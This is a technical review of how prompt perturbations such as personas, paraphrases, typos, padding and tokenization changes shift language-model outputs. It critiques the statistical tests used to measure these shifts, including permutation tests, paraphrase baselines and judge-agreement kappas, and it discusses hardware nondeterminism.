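$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffles with } T \text{ at least as large as observed}\}}{1 + B}$$

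By convention, a p-value below 0.05 is significant. Sampling new responses for every comparison would also show how much $T$ varies by chance, but it would take far more model calls.

Suppose three responses to the original prompt all recommend seeing a doctor, and three responses to the perturbed prompt all recommend rest. Let the similarity be 1 for two responses with the same advice and 0.6 otherwise. $P_0$ then consists of three 1s and $P_1$ of nine 0.6s, so $T$ is 1 bit. There are 20 ways to split the six responses into two groups of three. $T$ is 1 bit for the two splits that separate the advice perfectly and about 0.009 bits for the other 18, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With three responses per prompt, the test can therefore never reach significance in this setting, however clear the difference. Four responses per prompt are enough, because the p-value for a perfect separation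 falls to 2/70, or 0.029.

The test must shuffle the responses, not the similarities. In the example there are 12 similarities, and 220 ways to choose which three of them go into $P_0$. Only one of these choices gives 1 bit, so shuffling similarities would produce a p-value of 1/220, about 0.005, from the same six responses. This wrongly treats 12 overlapping comparisons as independent observations. With 20 responses per prompt, each original response enters 39 of the 590 similarities, so one odd response shifts all 39. Rauba and colleagues explain that this correlation breaks the test's central assumption that shuffling leaves the probabilities unchanged when the edit has no effect. The first version of their method, *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), describes shuffling the similarities, but the 2025 version corrects this.

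### Personas and paraphrases

To test the method, Rauba and colleagues put "Act as" and a role before a healthcare question. They expected four medical roles to leave the responses mostly unchanged and four other roles to change them. The table gives $T$ for five of the nine models they tested, with significant results in bold.

| Role | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
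| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | **0.41** | 0.16 |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | **0.24** | 0.22 |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | **0.30** | 0.18 |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Comedian | **0.32** | 0.24 | **0.36** | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | **0.26** | **0.31** | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Conference reviewer | **0.28** | **0.28** | **0.30** | 0.19 | 0.24 |
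| Child | 0.27 | **0.33** | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the eight results for medical roles is significant, while five of the eight for other roles are. Across the seven smaller models, 7 of 28 medical results and 6 of 28 others are significant. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust, which seems too strong. Llama-3.1-8B separates the two groups of roles as well as GPT-3.5 does. Phi-3-mini has no significant results, which could mean that roles don't affect its responses or that its responses vary too much for the test to detect an effect. The p-values are also not adjusted for the 72 tests in the full comparison, three or four of which would be significant by chance if no role had any effect.

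The size of $T$ is also hard to interpret. It is around 0.2 even where nothing is significant, because two finite sets of similarities always differ a little, so a $T$ of 0.20 doesn't mean that the responses moved a fifth of the way to the maximum. The relevant quantity is how far $T$ exceeds its average over the shuffles.

In the 2024 version, Rauba and colleagues also reworded a question without changing its meaning and recorded how often the shift in outputs was statistically significant. The share was 5% for GPT-3.5, 10% for Phi-3-mini, 15% for GPT-4, 18% for GPT-2, 25% for Llama-3.1-8B, 30% for Mistral-7B, 33% for Gemma-2-9B, 35% for the very small SmolLM-135M and 45% for MagicPrompt, a model made for writing image prompts. When there is no real shift, a test with a 5% threshold gives a false positive 5% of the time, so GPT-3.5's result is what one would expect if paraphrasing had no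 effect on it.

Rauba and colleagues have only weak evidence for the clear trend towards robustness they see in more advanced models. GPT-2, which dates from 2019, did better than Llama-3.1-8B, and GPT-4's 15% has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across repetitions. If this experiment shuffled similarities, as the 2024 description implies, some of the significant results are probably false positives.

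### What the permutation test can miss

The results depend heavily on the embedding model. The persona experiment used OpenAI's ada-002, and three of the eight roles had a significant effect on GPT-3.5. When Rauba and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other embedding models, all eight roles, including the four medical ones, had a significant effect with each of them. GPT-3.5's apparent stability under medical roles was therefore probably due to ada-002. The ordering of the roles depends less on the embedding model, since the child role had the largest effect with all four.

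Replacing JSD with energy distance also changes which shifts count as significant. Energy distance compares the average distance between two groups of responses with the average distance within each group. In one comparison, the shifts were significant for all eight roles with energy distance, but for two with JSD. Rauba and colleagues' numbers therefore don't support their description of the significance decisions as fairly consistent across distance measures.

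Cosine similarity can miss an important change in meaning. For example, an embedding model may place "This medicine is safe for children" and "This medicine is unsafe for children" close together because they share a topic and nearly all their words. The method assumes that distances between vectors follow human judgements of meaning, so it is worth checking that assumption on a few pairs of opposite answers first.

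There is also a blind spot that a perfect embedding would not remove. Take a question with two possible answers, and let the similarity of two responses depend only on whether they agree. If the probability of "yes" is $p$ under the original prompt and $q$ under the perturbed one, two responses to the original prompt agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. One response to each prompt agree with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. The difference is

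$$(p - q)(2p - 1)$$

which is zero whenever $p$ is 0.5. An edit could raise the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.9 while the expected make-up of $P_0$ and $P_1$ stayed identical, and larger samples would not make the test reliable. Treating the perturbed prompt as the original solves the problem here, because the difference becomes 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A researcher can run the test in both directions, or use a measure such as energy distance that also includes the similarities within the second group.

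For all these reasons, a non-significant result does not show that two output distributions are equal. Rauba and colleagues interpret it only as the absence of a detectable shift in meaning under the chosen similarity function. One of their experiments shows how weak this evidence can be. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for recommendations on heart disease. Some edits to the descriptions should not have mattered, such as a new name for the patient, while others should have changed the recommendation, such as a different cholesterol level. With the threshold set so that 5% of the irrelevant edits counted as shifts, the test detected between 2% and 23% of the relevant ones, according to their conference poster. Flagging edits at random at the same rate would catch 5%. The experiment does not establish whether the models ignored cholesterol or the test was too weak to detect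 a real change.

Simple counts have the same limitation. If 35 of 50 answers are "yes" under each of two prompts, the estimated shift is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.18. To argue that a model is stable, a researcher should report the interval and show that it excludes any shift large enough to matter.

### When harmless edits are significant

Large samples create the opposite problem. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician RA Fisher was great, and then changed "RA" to "R.A." With 168,700 answers to each version, the share of "yes" rose from about 0.870 to 0.948. (The paper gives the second question as "Was he great?" in one place and "Was he a great man?" in another, so the full stops may not be the only change.) About 210 answers per prompt would be enough to detect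 a shift of this size four times out of five.

The shift is real, so a test that finds it has not made an error. But it is of little use to someone who wants to know whether a more substantial edit has an effect, since almost any edit will be significant once the sample is large enough. Acharyya and colleagues therefore change the null hypothesis, which is the claim that the test tries to reject. Their null hypothesis is that the new prompt behaves like at least one harmless rewording of the original. They estimate the probability of "yes" for $m$ such rewordings, $\hat p_1, \dots, \hat p_m$, and for the new prompt, $\hat p'$, and compute

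$$T = \min_{j} |\hat p_j - \hat p'|$$

The result is significant if $T$ exceeds a threshold. If three rewordings have probabilities of 0.86, 0.90 and 0.95, a new prompt at 0.93 is only 0.02 from the nearest and is treated as harmless, while one at 0.60 is 0.26 away. With a fixed number of model calls, using more rewordings covers more of the harmless range but leaves fewer samples for each. Using more rewordings also raises the chance that one noisy estimate lands near $\hat p'$ by accident and hides a real difference. Acharyya and colleagues derive a way to balance these effects for yes/no answers and prove that the false-alarm rate approaches the chosen level as the sample grows.

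This test is suited to studying a particular edit, but it would be a poor measure of robustness because an unstable model passes easily. If harmless rewordings move the probability of "yes" anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, almost no new prompt will stand out, even though that wide range is the instability a robustness study is meant to detect.

*When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) gives similar advice for surveys in which language models play the respondents. It recommends presenting each message in several equivalent wordings and using a permutation test that accounts for the different wordings, instead of a standard test such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

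### Separating an edit's meaning from its wording

Many studies of bias use counterfactual prompting, which means changing one attribute in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and attributing any change in the output to that attribute. Yang and colleagues object that an edit can't change only the attribute, because it also changes the words, the tokens and sometimes the grammar. For example, a prompt can convey that a patient is female with the line "Patient gender: female" or with pronouns, and a model may react differently to each. In causal inference terms, the edit is a compound treatment, so researchers can't attribute its effect to one component without further evidence.

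Their remedy is to compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens. Length matters because longer rewordings do more. On two yes/no questions about patient care, the flip rate of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 6% to 14% and from 5% to 13% as the paraphrase grew from 5% to 60% of the tokens. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write the paraphrases, with up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point of the target. When it failed, they chose the closest attempt that didn't exceed the target, so that the baseline would not be too generous. If $x_i$ is the original prompt, $x'_i$ the targeted edit and $x''_i$ the matched paraphrase, the quantity to test is

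$$\Delta_i = D(x_i, x'_i) - D(x_i, x''_i)$$

where $D$ is the divergence between the output distributions for the two prompts. A targeted edit has an effect of its own, beyond general sensitivity to wording, if $\Delta_i$ is above zero on average.

Yang and colleagues first applied this to 919 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, after removing those where the patient's gender was clinically relevant. They used two smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 reasoning model by training them on R1's outputs.

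| Model | Measure | Gender swap | Paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Flip rate | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| 8B | JSD | 0.101 | 0.096 | 0.285 |
| 70B | Flip rate | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |
| 70B | JSD | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0.016 |

General sensitivity to wording could account for almost all of the 8B model's 14.9% flip rate, which without the paraphrases would look like evidence that the model treats men and women differently. For the larger model, the gender swap flips about 13 more of the 919 questions than the paraphrase does, though neither p-value would remain significant after correcting for the four tests in the table. The larger model changes its answers less often under both kinds of edit, which may be why a small extra effect is visible.

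### The MedPerturb reanalysis

MedPerturb is a benchmark for the effect of gender and writing style on medical advice from language models. It reported that changing either influenced models more than human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with matched paraphrases on 100 patient descriptions, using Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The four edits swapped gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or added colourful language such as "really" and exclamation marks. For each description, the model decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they needed resources such as a lab test or referral.

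With five measures of change, there were 120 tests, of which five were significant. All five significant results involved the colourful style and the 8B model. No gender edit had a significant effect on any question for either model.

Yang and colleagues correct for multiple tests with the Bonferroni method, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. They apply it separately to each group of 12 tests that share a model and a measure, so the threshold is 0.05/12, or about 0.004. Correcting for all 120 tests at once would lower it to 0.0004, and at least one of the five significant results, a flip rate with a p-value of 0.001, would no longer be significant. All five results also come from one edit on two questions, measured by flip rate, JSD and KL, so they are not separate discoveries.

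The matching also worked less well for this edit. Colourful rewrites were often so long that GPT-5.2 couldn't produce a paraphrase of equal length. For edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, nearly all of them style edits, only 43 of 196 paraphrases were within the tolerance, and all the others were too short. A baseline that is too short makes the edit's effect look larger than it is. Half of the colourful paraphrases reached at least 97% of their target, so Yang and colleagues doubt this explains the whole effect. For gender edits, 196 of 200 paraphrases matched, which makes those null results more trustworthy on this point, but 100 patient descriptions are too few to rule out small effects.

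The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. When Yang and colleagues replaced the matched paraphrase with a single irrelevant sentence ("A family member came with me to the appointment."), the uncertain and colourful styles had significant effects on several questions. For the 8B model on the home-care question, the colourful style produced 26 percentage points more flips than the irrelevant sentence, compared with 17 more than the matched paraphrase. Much of the difference is probably due to the irrelevant sentence being so short.

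Sampling noise alone is an even weaker baseline. In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues drew 10 answers for each version of a prompt and compared them with a permutation test. The answers shifted by more than sampling noise in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but only two of those 14 shifts were also larger than the shift from paraphrasing on any measure. The two tests use different data and statistics, so the difference in baseline may not explain the whole gap between 14 and two.

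This experiment also shows that two models can shift by similar amounts even though only one shift is statistically significant. On the home-care question, the gender swap produced mean JSDs of 0.0201 and 0.0192 in the two models. The shift was significant only for the 70B model, whose answers varied by chance less than half as much as the other model's. Because a model with less random variation can show more significant shifts without larger changes in its answers, the share of significant paraphrases in Rauba and colleagues' experiment is a doubtful way to rank models.

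To check that their method could detect a strong effect, Yang and colleagues asked the models whether the patient was male. Swapping the patient's gender flipped 87% of the 8B model's answers and 96% of the 70B model's, far above the paraphrase baseline. Adding a year to the patient's age had almost no effect, as expected.

Paraphrasing a prompt can change its meaning, so some of the output changes in the baseline may be justified. A targeted edit then needs a larger effect to exceed the baseline. A null result means that the edit had no larger effect than this set of paraphrases, but the attribute may still affect the output.

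### What each measure can detect

The original MedPerturb analysis used mutual information, which measures how well the answers to the original prompts predict the answers to the edited ones. A lower value suggests less stability. Like flip rate, mutual information uses only final answers, so it misses the same shifts.

Mutual information also works poorly when answers are lopsided. On the question about resources, the 8B model answered "yes" for 99 of the 100 original descriptions, so mutual information could not exceed about 0.08 bits however stable the model was. In Yang and colleagues' simulations for this question, mutual information failed to detect effects of any size, while JSD and KL kept their full sensitivity.

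JSD also gives each prompt one value for the edit and one for the paraphrase, so a paired test can remove the differences between easy and difficult prompts. Mutual information and flip rate each give a single number for the whole dataset. To estimate their uncertainty, Yang and colleagues use the bootstrap, drawing prompts from the dataset at random with replacement and recomputing the measure 1,000 times.

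The simulations computed JSD and KL from exact probabilities, but flip rate and mutual information from one random answer per prompt. Some of JSD's advantage therefore comes from having the probabilities, and a researcher who can only sample would have to draw many answers per prompt to get it.

None of these measures shows the direction of a shift, which is what regression adds. For the experiment on biographies of professors and nurses, Yang and colleagues set $d_i = 1$ when the edit made biography $i$ female and $d_i = -1$ when it made it male, and fitted

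$$\Delta z_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\Delta z_i$ is the change in the log-odds of "professor" and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the edit's direction does not explain. Random reactions to wording go both ways and largely cancel, so even a small consistent effect becomes visible. With 4,472 biographies, $\beta$ was −0.485 for Qwen3-32B and −0.524 for Qwen3-8B. An effect of −0.485 would lower the probability of "professor" from 0.50 to 0.38 in a case that was evenly balanced. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, flip rate and mutual information no longer detected an effect in the 8B model, with p-values of 0.093 and 0.078. The p-value for JSD was 0.00002, and $\beta$ was −0.551.

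Direction also matters for another of Yang and colleagues' null results. DiscrimEval is a benchmark of yes/no decisions about a person whose age, race and gender vary. Across 70 scenarios, changing the person from white to Black raised Llama-3.1-70B's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.73. None of the 14 profile changes had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase on any of the five measures. But these tests compare the size of the change, not its direction. Paraphrases that raised the log-odds by 1 in half of the scenarios and lowered them by 1 in the other half would produce the same amount of change, but their average effect would be zero. The null result is therefore compatible with a consistent preference, and comparing signed averages would be a better test of whether there is one.

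### Noise from the hardware

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the same prompt can still produce different responses. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. In the usual floating-point format, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

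The order of the arithmetic changes because servers process requests from many users together in batches. The programs that do the arithmetic divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes, and the size depends on how busy the server is. Given exactly the same batch, the server would return the same output. But users can't see or control who else is sending requests, so the variation looks random to them.

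In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how token probabilities change with the other requests in the batch. They ran exam questions 50 times on four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and compared probabilities only up to the point where the generated texts first diverged. For about 90% of the leading tokens' probabilities, the gap between the highest and lowest was under 0.01%. In roughly 1% of cases it reached 5%. Results were similar across models and on four kinds of processor.

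Nearly all the movement was in probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 because of how the softmax function converts logits to probabilities. Fu and colleagues found that rounding disturbs the logits by similar amounts whatever the probability. With two candidate tokens, a small change $\delta$ in the difference between their logits changes the probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\delta$. This is 0.25$\delta$ at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.01$\delta$ at 0.99. Rounding therefore has the most effect when the two tokens are about equally likely, and it can then change which one ranks first.

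In a long response, one such flip can change everything that follows. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups that differed in processor type, number of processors and batch size. In one set-up, the most likely token was "know" at 49.75%, followed by "have" at 43.91%. In another, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. The total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.03, even though the prompt was the same.

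When a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model ran in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, over 90% of questions in the mathematics benchmark MATH500 produced different texts somewhere among the 12 set-ups. In the more precise 32-bit format, FP32, 2.2% did. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across set-ups in BF16 and zero in FP32. Short answers should vary less than these long chains of reasoning, but a study that counts any changed word as a changed response, as Maloyan's experiment did, can still record a lot of instability that the prompt didn't cause.

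Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. This may be because Fu and colleagues used one processor and Yuan and colleagues used two or four. Either way, if all the original prompts are run at a quiet hour and all the perturbed ones at a busy hour, the difference in server load could be mistaken for an effect of the edit. Mixing the two kinds of prompt in random order, and including repeats of the unchanged prompt, avoids this.

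Researchers who run their own models can remove most of the noise. Yuan and colleagues stored the weights in 16 bits but calculated in 32, which cut the share of diverging texts to below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the arithmetic so that the order of operations does not depend on batch size, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the open-source server SGLang adopted this approach.

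Users of commercial reasoning models often cannot turn off sampling. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, reports that OpenAI's interface returns an error when a user sets the temperature for a reasoning model, while DeepSeek's accepts the setting and ignores it. Two runs of one prompt on DeepSeek's R1 at a nominal temperature of zero gave the same final answer by different derivations. With such models, the only way to obtain a null baseline is to send the unchanged prompt many times and measure how much the responses vary.

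## How far the outputs of recent models move

Most tests of recent models record whether an answer is right, and hardly any record probabilities. Their results therefore show how a perturbation affects performance, but not how far it moves the output distribution.

### Typos, padding and paraphrases

In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues measured the accuracy of eight models on six multiple-choice exams, ranging from school science to graduate-level questions. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, were leading commercial models in 2025, but newer ones have since replaced them. The other six are open-weight, so anyone can download them. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most damaging edit of each kind, averaged over the exams.

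| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level edits | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | none |
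| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | none |

Word-level edits include typos, stray spaces, split or merged words, and missing common words such as "of". Padding adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks to each end of the text. Added text is a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.

The word-level edits are heavy. By default, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, and the stray-space edit inserts up to ten spaces after roughly one character in ten. A much lighter edit, adding spaces around punctuation, lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by 1.1 points or less. The word-level column also shows the worst of six edits, while the other columns show the worst of three, which makes word-level edits look somewhat worse.

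Quotation marks caused most of the accuracy loss from padding. They lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 16.5 points, while line breaks lowered it by 1.6 and spaces did not lower it. They also caused the study's headline drop of about 21%, which was measured on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Effects can compound, and on one exam some pairs of edits lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to 45 points. The effect of a pair depended on the order in which the researchers applied the edits.

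Paraphrases barely affected any model except GPT-5, and both Llama-3.1 models did better with them. Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. People's own rewordings could therefore lower performance more.

Ten quite different edits, from merged words to personas, each lowered GPT-5's score by between 3.6 and 5.7 points, while padding barely changed it. The losses are oddly uniform, and could come from some difference between the runs rather than from ten separate weaknesses. The researchers ran each condition only once. They also used GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its usual performance may be better.

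### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

Accuracy varies between questions because some are harder, and between versions of one question because of the wording. Romanou and colleagues separate the two. Let $a_i$ be the share of versions of question $i$ that a model answers correctly. If each answer scores 1 or 0, the variance of all the scores is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_i(a_i) + \mathbb{E}_i[a_i(1-a_i)]$$

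The first term reflects task difficulty and is large when the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The second reflects sensitivity to the prompt, and its share of the total is the brittleness score. Suppose a model always answers one question correctly, always misses another, and gets a third right in half of its versions. Task difficulty then contributes 0.167 and prompt sensitivity contributes 0.083, so the brittleness score is one third.

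Brittleness was roughly one half for most of the open-weight models and a little over one quarter for the commercial ones. It exceeded one half on MMLU and GPQA, while difficulty accounted for most of the variance on the other four exams. These figures are upper limits because there was only one run per version, so an answer that changed through random sampling or hardware noise counts as an effect of the prompt.

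A high brittleness score also doesn't have to mean that many answers change. For example, two models might each give inconsistent answers to 20% of the questions, getting three in four versions of those questions right. If the stronger model always answers the other 80% correctly, its total variance is only 0.0475 and its brittleness is 79%. If the weaker model always answers 50% correctly and always misses 30%, its total variance is 0.2275 and its brittleness is 16%, even though both models are equally unstable. As models improve and the questions no longer differ much in difficulty for them, brittleness can rise even if sensitivity to wording stays the same.

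A single perturbation also changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. These changes were often small, since one swap between neighbours counts as a change and still gives a Spearman correlation, which measures agreement between rankings, of 0.94. Spaces around punctuation produced an average correlation of 0.91, so their typical effect was small. Quotation marks and line breaks lowered the average to between 0.63 and 0.67, which is a large change in the ranking. Without a null baseline, it is unclear how many of the small swaps are noise.

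### Shifts that come from the scoring

Some of the measured sensitivity probably comes from how the answers are scored. In Brittlebench, the models could reason freely but had to put their final choice in a marked answer field. The scoring program checked only that field, so a response that named the right option elsewhere scored zero.

When the prompt included a few solved examples, padding with quotation marks reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 33% to 11%. Most of the questions have four or five options, so a model that was confused but still answering should score about 20% to 25%, the same as random guessing. Llama-3.1-8B probably scored lower because it gave no readable answer to around half of the questions.

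This is still a shift in the output distribution, because the text of the response has changed, but it is weaker evidence that the model would now choose a different option. Reading the probabilities of the option letters directly would help to distinguish a change in the text from a change in the chosen option, although a model that is likely to write an explanation first may assign low probability to all of the letters.

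On HumanEval, a test in which models complete short programs, word-level edits caused almost total failure because the models copied the errors into their code. In one case a model wrote "numbe r" instead of "number", and the code would not run. Romanou and colleagues note that the intended logic was intact. It is debatable whether this is a fault, since a good assistant would repair the name, but programmers normally want names copied exactly.

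### Changing the tokens but not the program

Computer code allows a cleaner test, since a programming language's grammar determines which edits leave a program's behaviour unchanged. *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) used 24 such edits. Eighteen insert a space where the language ignores it, and six change the style of names, for example from "sortedLst" to "sorted_lst". Either kind can change how a model's tokenizer divides the text. For example, ".factorial" becomes the tokens ".factor" and "ial", but with a space after the dot, "factorial" is one token. In one translation task, adding this space turned a wrong answer into a correct one.

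Li and colleagues tested nine open models, with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, on fixing bugs, summarising code and translating between Java and Python. Automated tests checked whether each output worked. The researchers measured accuracy and flips in correctness, the share of affected inputs whose output went from working to failing or the reverse.

Most edits changed accuracy by less than one point when averaged over the models, because gains and losses mostly cancelled out. But naming edits flipped correctness in 9.3% of cases and spacing edits in 8.3%. The largest loss of accuracy was 8.3 points, for Llama-3 8B on Java programs with a space after every operator. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the most accurate model, had a correctness flip rate of 6.1% overall but up to 60% for a single edit. Extreme values are more likely when an edit applies to only a few programs.

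The edits change the characters as well as the tokenization, and programmers use naming styles to signal what a name refers to, so tokenization may not be the only cause of the flipped results. Comparing inputs within each group of edits gives better evidence. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, naming edits flipped 10.6% of the results when they changed how the tokenizer split at least one name, and 6.6% when they did not. Program length could explain some of this difference, because longer programs contain more names that could change and their results may also flip more easily.

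To see where the difference arises, Li and colleagues compared the model's hidden states before and after each edit, at the last token of every altered sequence. Cosine similarity was almost zero at the input layer, because different tokens have different input vectors. For most edits it rose in the middle layers, which suggests that the model partly recovers the shared meaning, and fell again at the output. Similarity stayed low even in the middle layers for two edits, one that puts a space inside empty parentheses and one that puts a space between a closing parenthesis and a full stop.

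Models may be sensitive to these forms partly because they rarely see them in training, but rarity can't be the whole explanation. On GitHub, a space inside empty Java parentheses is about 700 times rarer than the usual form. A space between a full stop and a name was also among the most disruptive edits, yet it is fairly common, appearing 16% as often as the usual form in Java and 38% as often in Python.

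### Shifts with a direction

*PARSE* (Lacalamita, 2026) measures shifts in the distribution of outputs rather than in accuracy. The thesis covers two tasks without a single correct answer: recommending films and rating whether a way of sharing information in education is appropriate. Lacalamita sent GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-7B the same requests with altered grammar, typos or dialect, and compared features of the responses, such as the average audience rating and genre of the films. The models are older or small, and the method uses generated outputs rather than token probabilities.

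Grammatical rewrites had little effect, while typos and dialect shifted the outputs significantly in both tasks. The shifts went in a consistent direction across the models, towards higher-rated, more generic films and more restrictive privacy ratings.

These shifts don't average out, so people who write in a non-standard dialect get a different service. Lacalamita suggests that training on human preferences could contribute to the shifts, because reward models tend to favour standard American English. The three models' outputs alone cannot show whether this is a cause.

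### Judges and human annotators

Researchers increasingly use language models to grade other models' responses. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewording the grading instructions changes the grades (*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*). They gave five models an original instruction and four paraphrases for each task, at a temperature close to zero. Some tasks asked for a yes or no, and others for a score up to 5 or 10. Human annotators judged the paraphrases largely equivalent, rating them 76 out of 100.

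The study measures agreement between final scores with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If a judge answers "yes" 80% of the time under each of two instructions, the agreement expected by chance is 68%. An observed agreement of 80% then gives a kappa of only 0.375, so kappa can be low even when most grades stay the same.

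| Comparison | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Same instruction, temperature near 0 | 0.89 |
| Human annotators, reworded instructions | 0.80 |
| Models, reworded: is the answer supported by the evidence? | 0.69 |
| Models, reworded: is the answer correct? | 0.47 |
| Models, reworded: average over tasks | 0.40 |
| Same instruction, temperature 0.7 | 0.39 |
| Models, reworded: overall quality of a dialogue | 0.26 |

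Subasic and colleagues describe the fall as from 0.89 to 0.24, although their results by task and model average 0.40. Either way, the drop is large, and about the same size as the effect of raising the temperature to 0.7 without changing the prompt. A researcher who already samples grades at that temperature is accepting a similar amount of disagreement.

Human graders provide a baseline for judging how much of this shift is a fault. Ten professional annotators graded 650 items using the same paraphrased instructions, and their agreement with one another gave a kappa of 0.80. The models did worse, even though the comparison favours them because each model is compared only with itself, while differences of opinion between annotators should lower the human value. That value is less certain than it looks, however, because Krippendorff's alpha, a closely related measure, was 0.63 in the same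 study.

Earlier research that Subasic and colleagues cite found that rewording the guidelines also lowered agreement between human annotators, by about 0.09 to 0.11. Some of that drop is probably reasonable, because two instructions rarely have exactly the same emphasis, and requiring no shift would hold models to a standard that careful people don't meet. But the models' average drop of about 0.5 is roughly five times as large, and differences in emphasis between such similar instructions seem unlikely to justify it.

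Some shifts would be unacceptable even if people's answers shifted as much. A judge model is used for measurement, and a small bias that always favours one type of response can distort a comparison more than larger random errors. In film recommendations, some variation is harmless and may even be welcome.

The practical effect of the rewording depended on the task. On the three datasets with public human ratings, it changed the correlation between a judge's scores and human scores by at most 0.02. But when the judges ranked four models on the correctness of their answers, 43% of the rank positions changed between instructions, and the top model changed in three of four comparisons with the original instruction. In one dialogue task, the rankings never changed. Correctness had one of the higher kappas, so stable individual grades do not guarantee a stable ranking. If the four models had similar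 scores, even a few changed grades could reorder them.

Combining grades from several versions of an instruction can improve their correlation with human scores. A simple majority vote across five versions gave correlations between 0.44 and 0.47. Keeping only the grades on which more than half of the versions agreed raised these to between 0.55 and 0.63. However, this method discards cases without a clear majority, which may be the hardest to grade. On tasks with more than two possible scores, 41% of cases had no majority.

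### Whether larger or newer models shift less

Larger models within a family are usually somewhat steadier, but the pattern is uneven. In Brittlebench, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 lost 21.6 points from padding, while the 70-billion version lost 10.5. The difference was smaller for word-level edits, with losses of 9.4 and 7.1 points. Among the Qwen3 models, the mid-sized model was by far the most sensitive to padding. With solved examples in the prompt, the largest Qwen3 model lost 18 points from typos and the smallest lost 9.

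The code experiments show a similar pattern. For spacing edits, the largest model in each of the three families had a lower flip rate for correctness than the smallest: 8.5% against 10.2% for Llama-3, 5.7% against 7.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder, and 6.3% against 8.4% for DeepSeek-Coder. The medium-sized models were no steadier than the small ones, and for naming edits the largest Qwen model had a slightly higher flip rate than the smallest.

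These comparisons may understate the benefit of size. If a model fails a task under every format, no flip is counted, however much its output changes. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B started with 34% of Java tasks correct and the 32-billion-parameter version with 70%, so the larger model had many more correct outputs that could become incorrect.

There is less evidence on newer generations. Subasic and colleagues argue that judge instability persists in them, based on a comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5.1. But the kappas they report for GPT-5.1, from 0.82 on objective tasks to 0.25 on summaries, measure how well the two models agree with each other, not how much GPT-5.1's grades change when someone rewords its instructions. In the persona and paraphrase tests by Rauba and colleagues, the trend towards robustness in more advanced models was weak.

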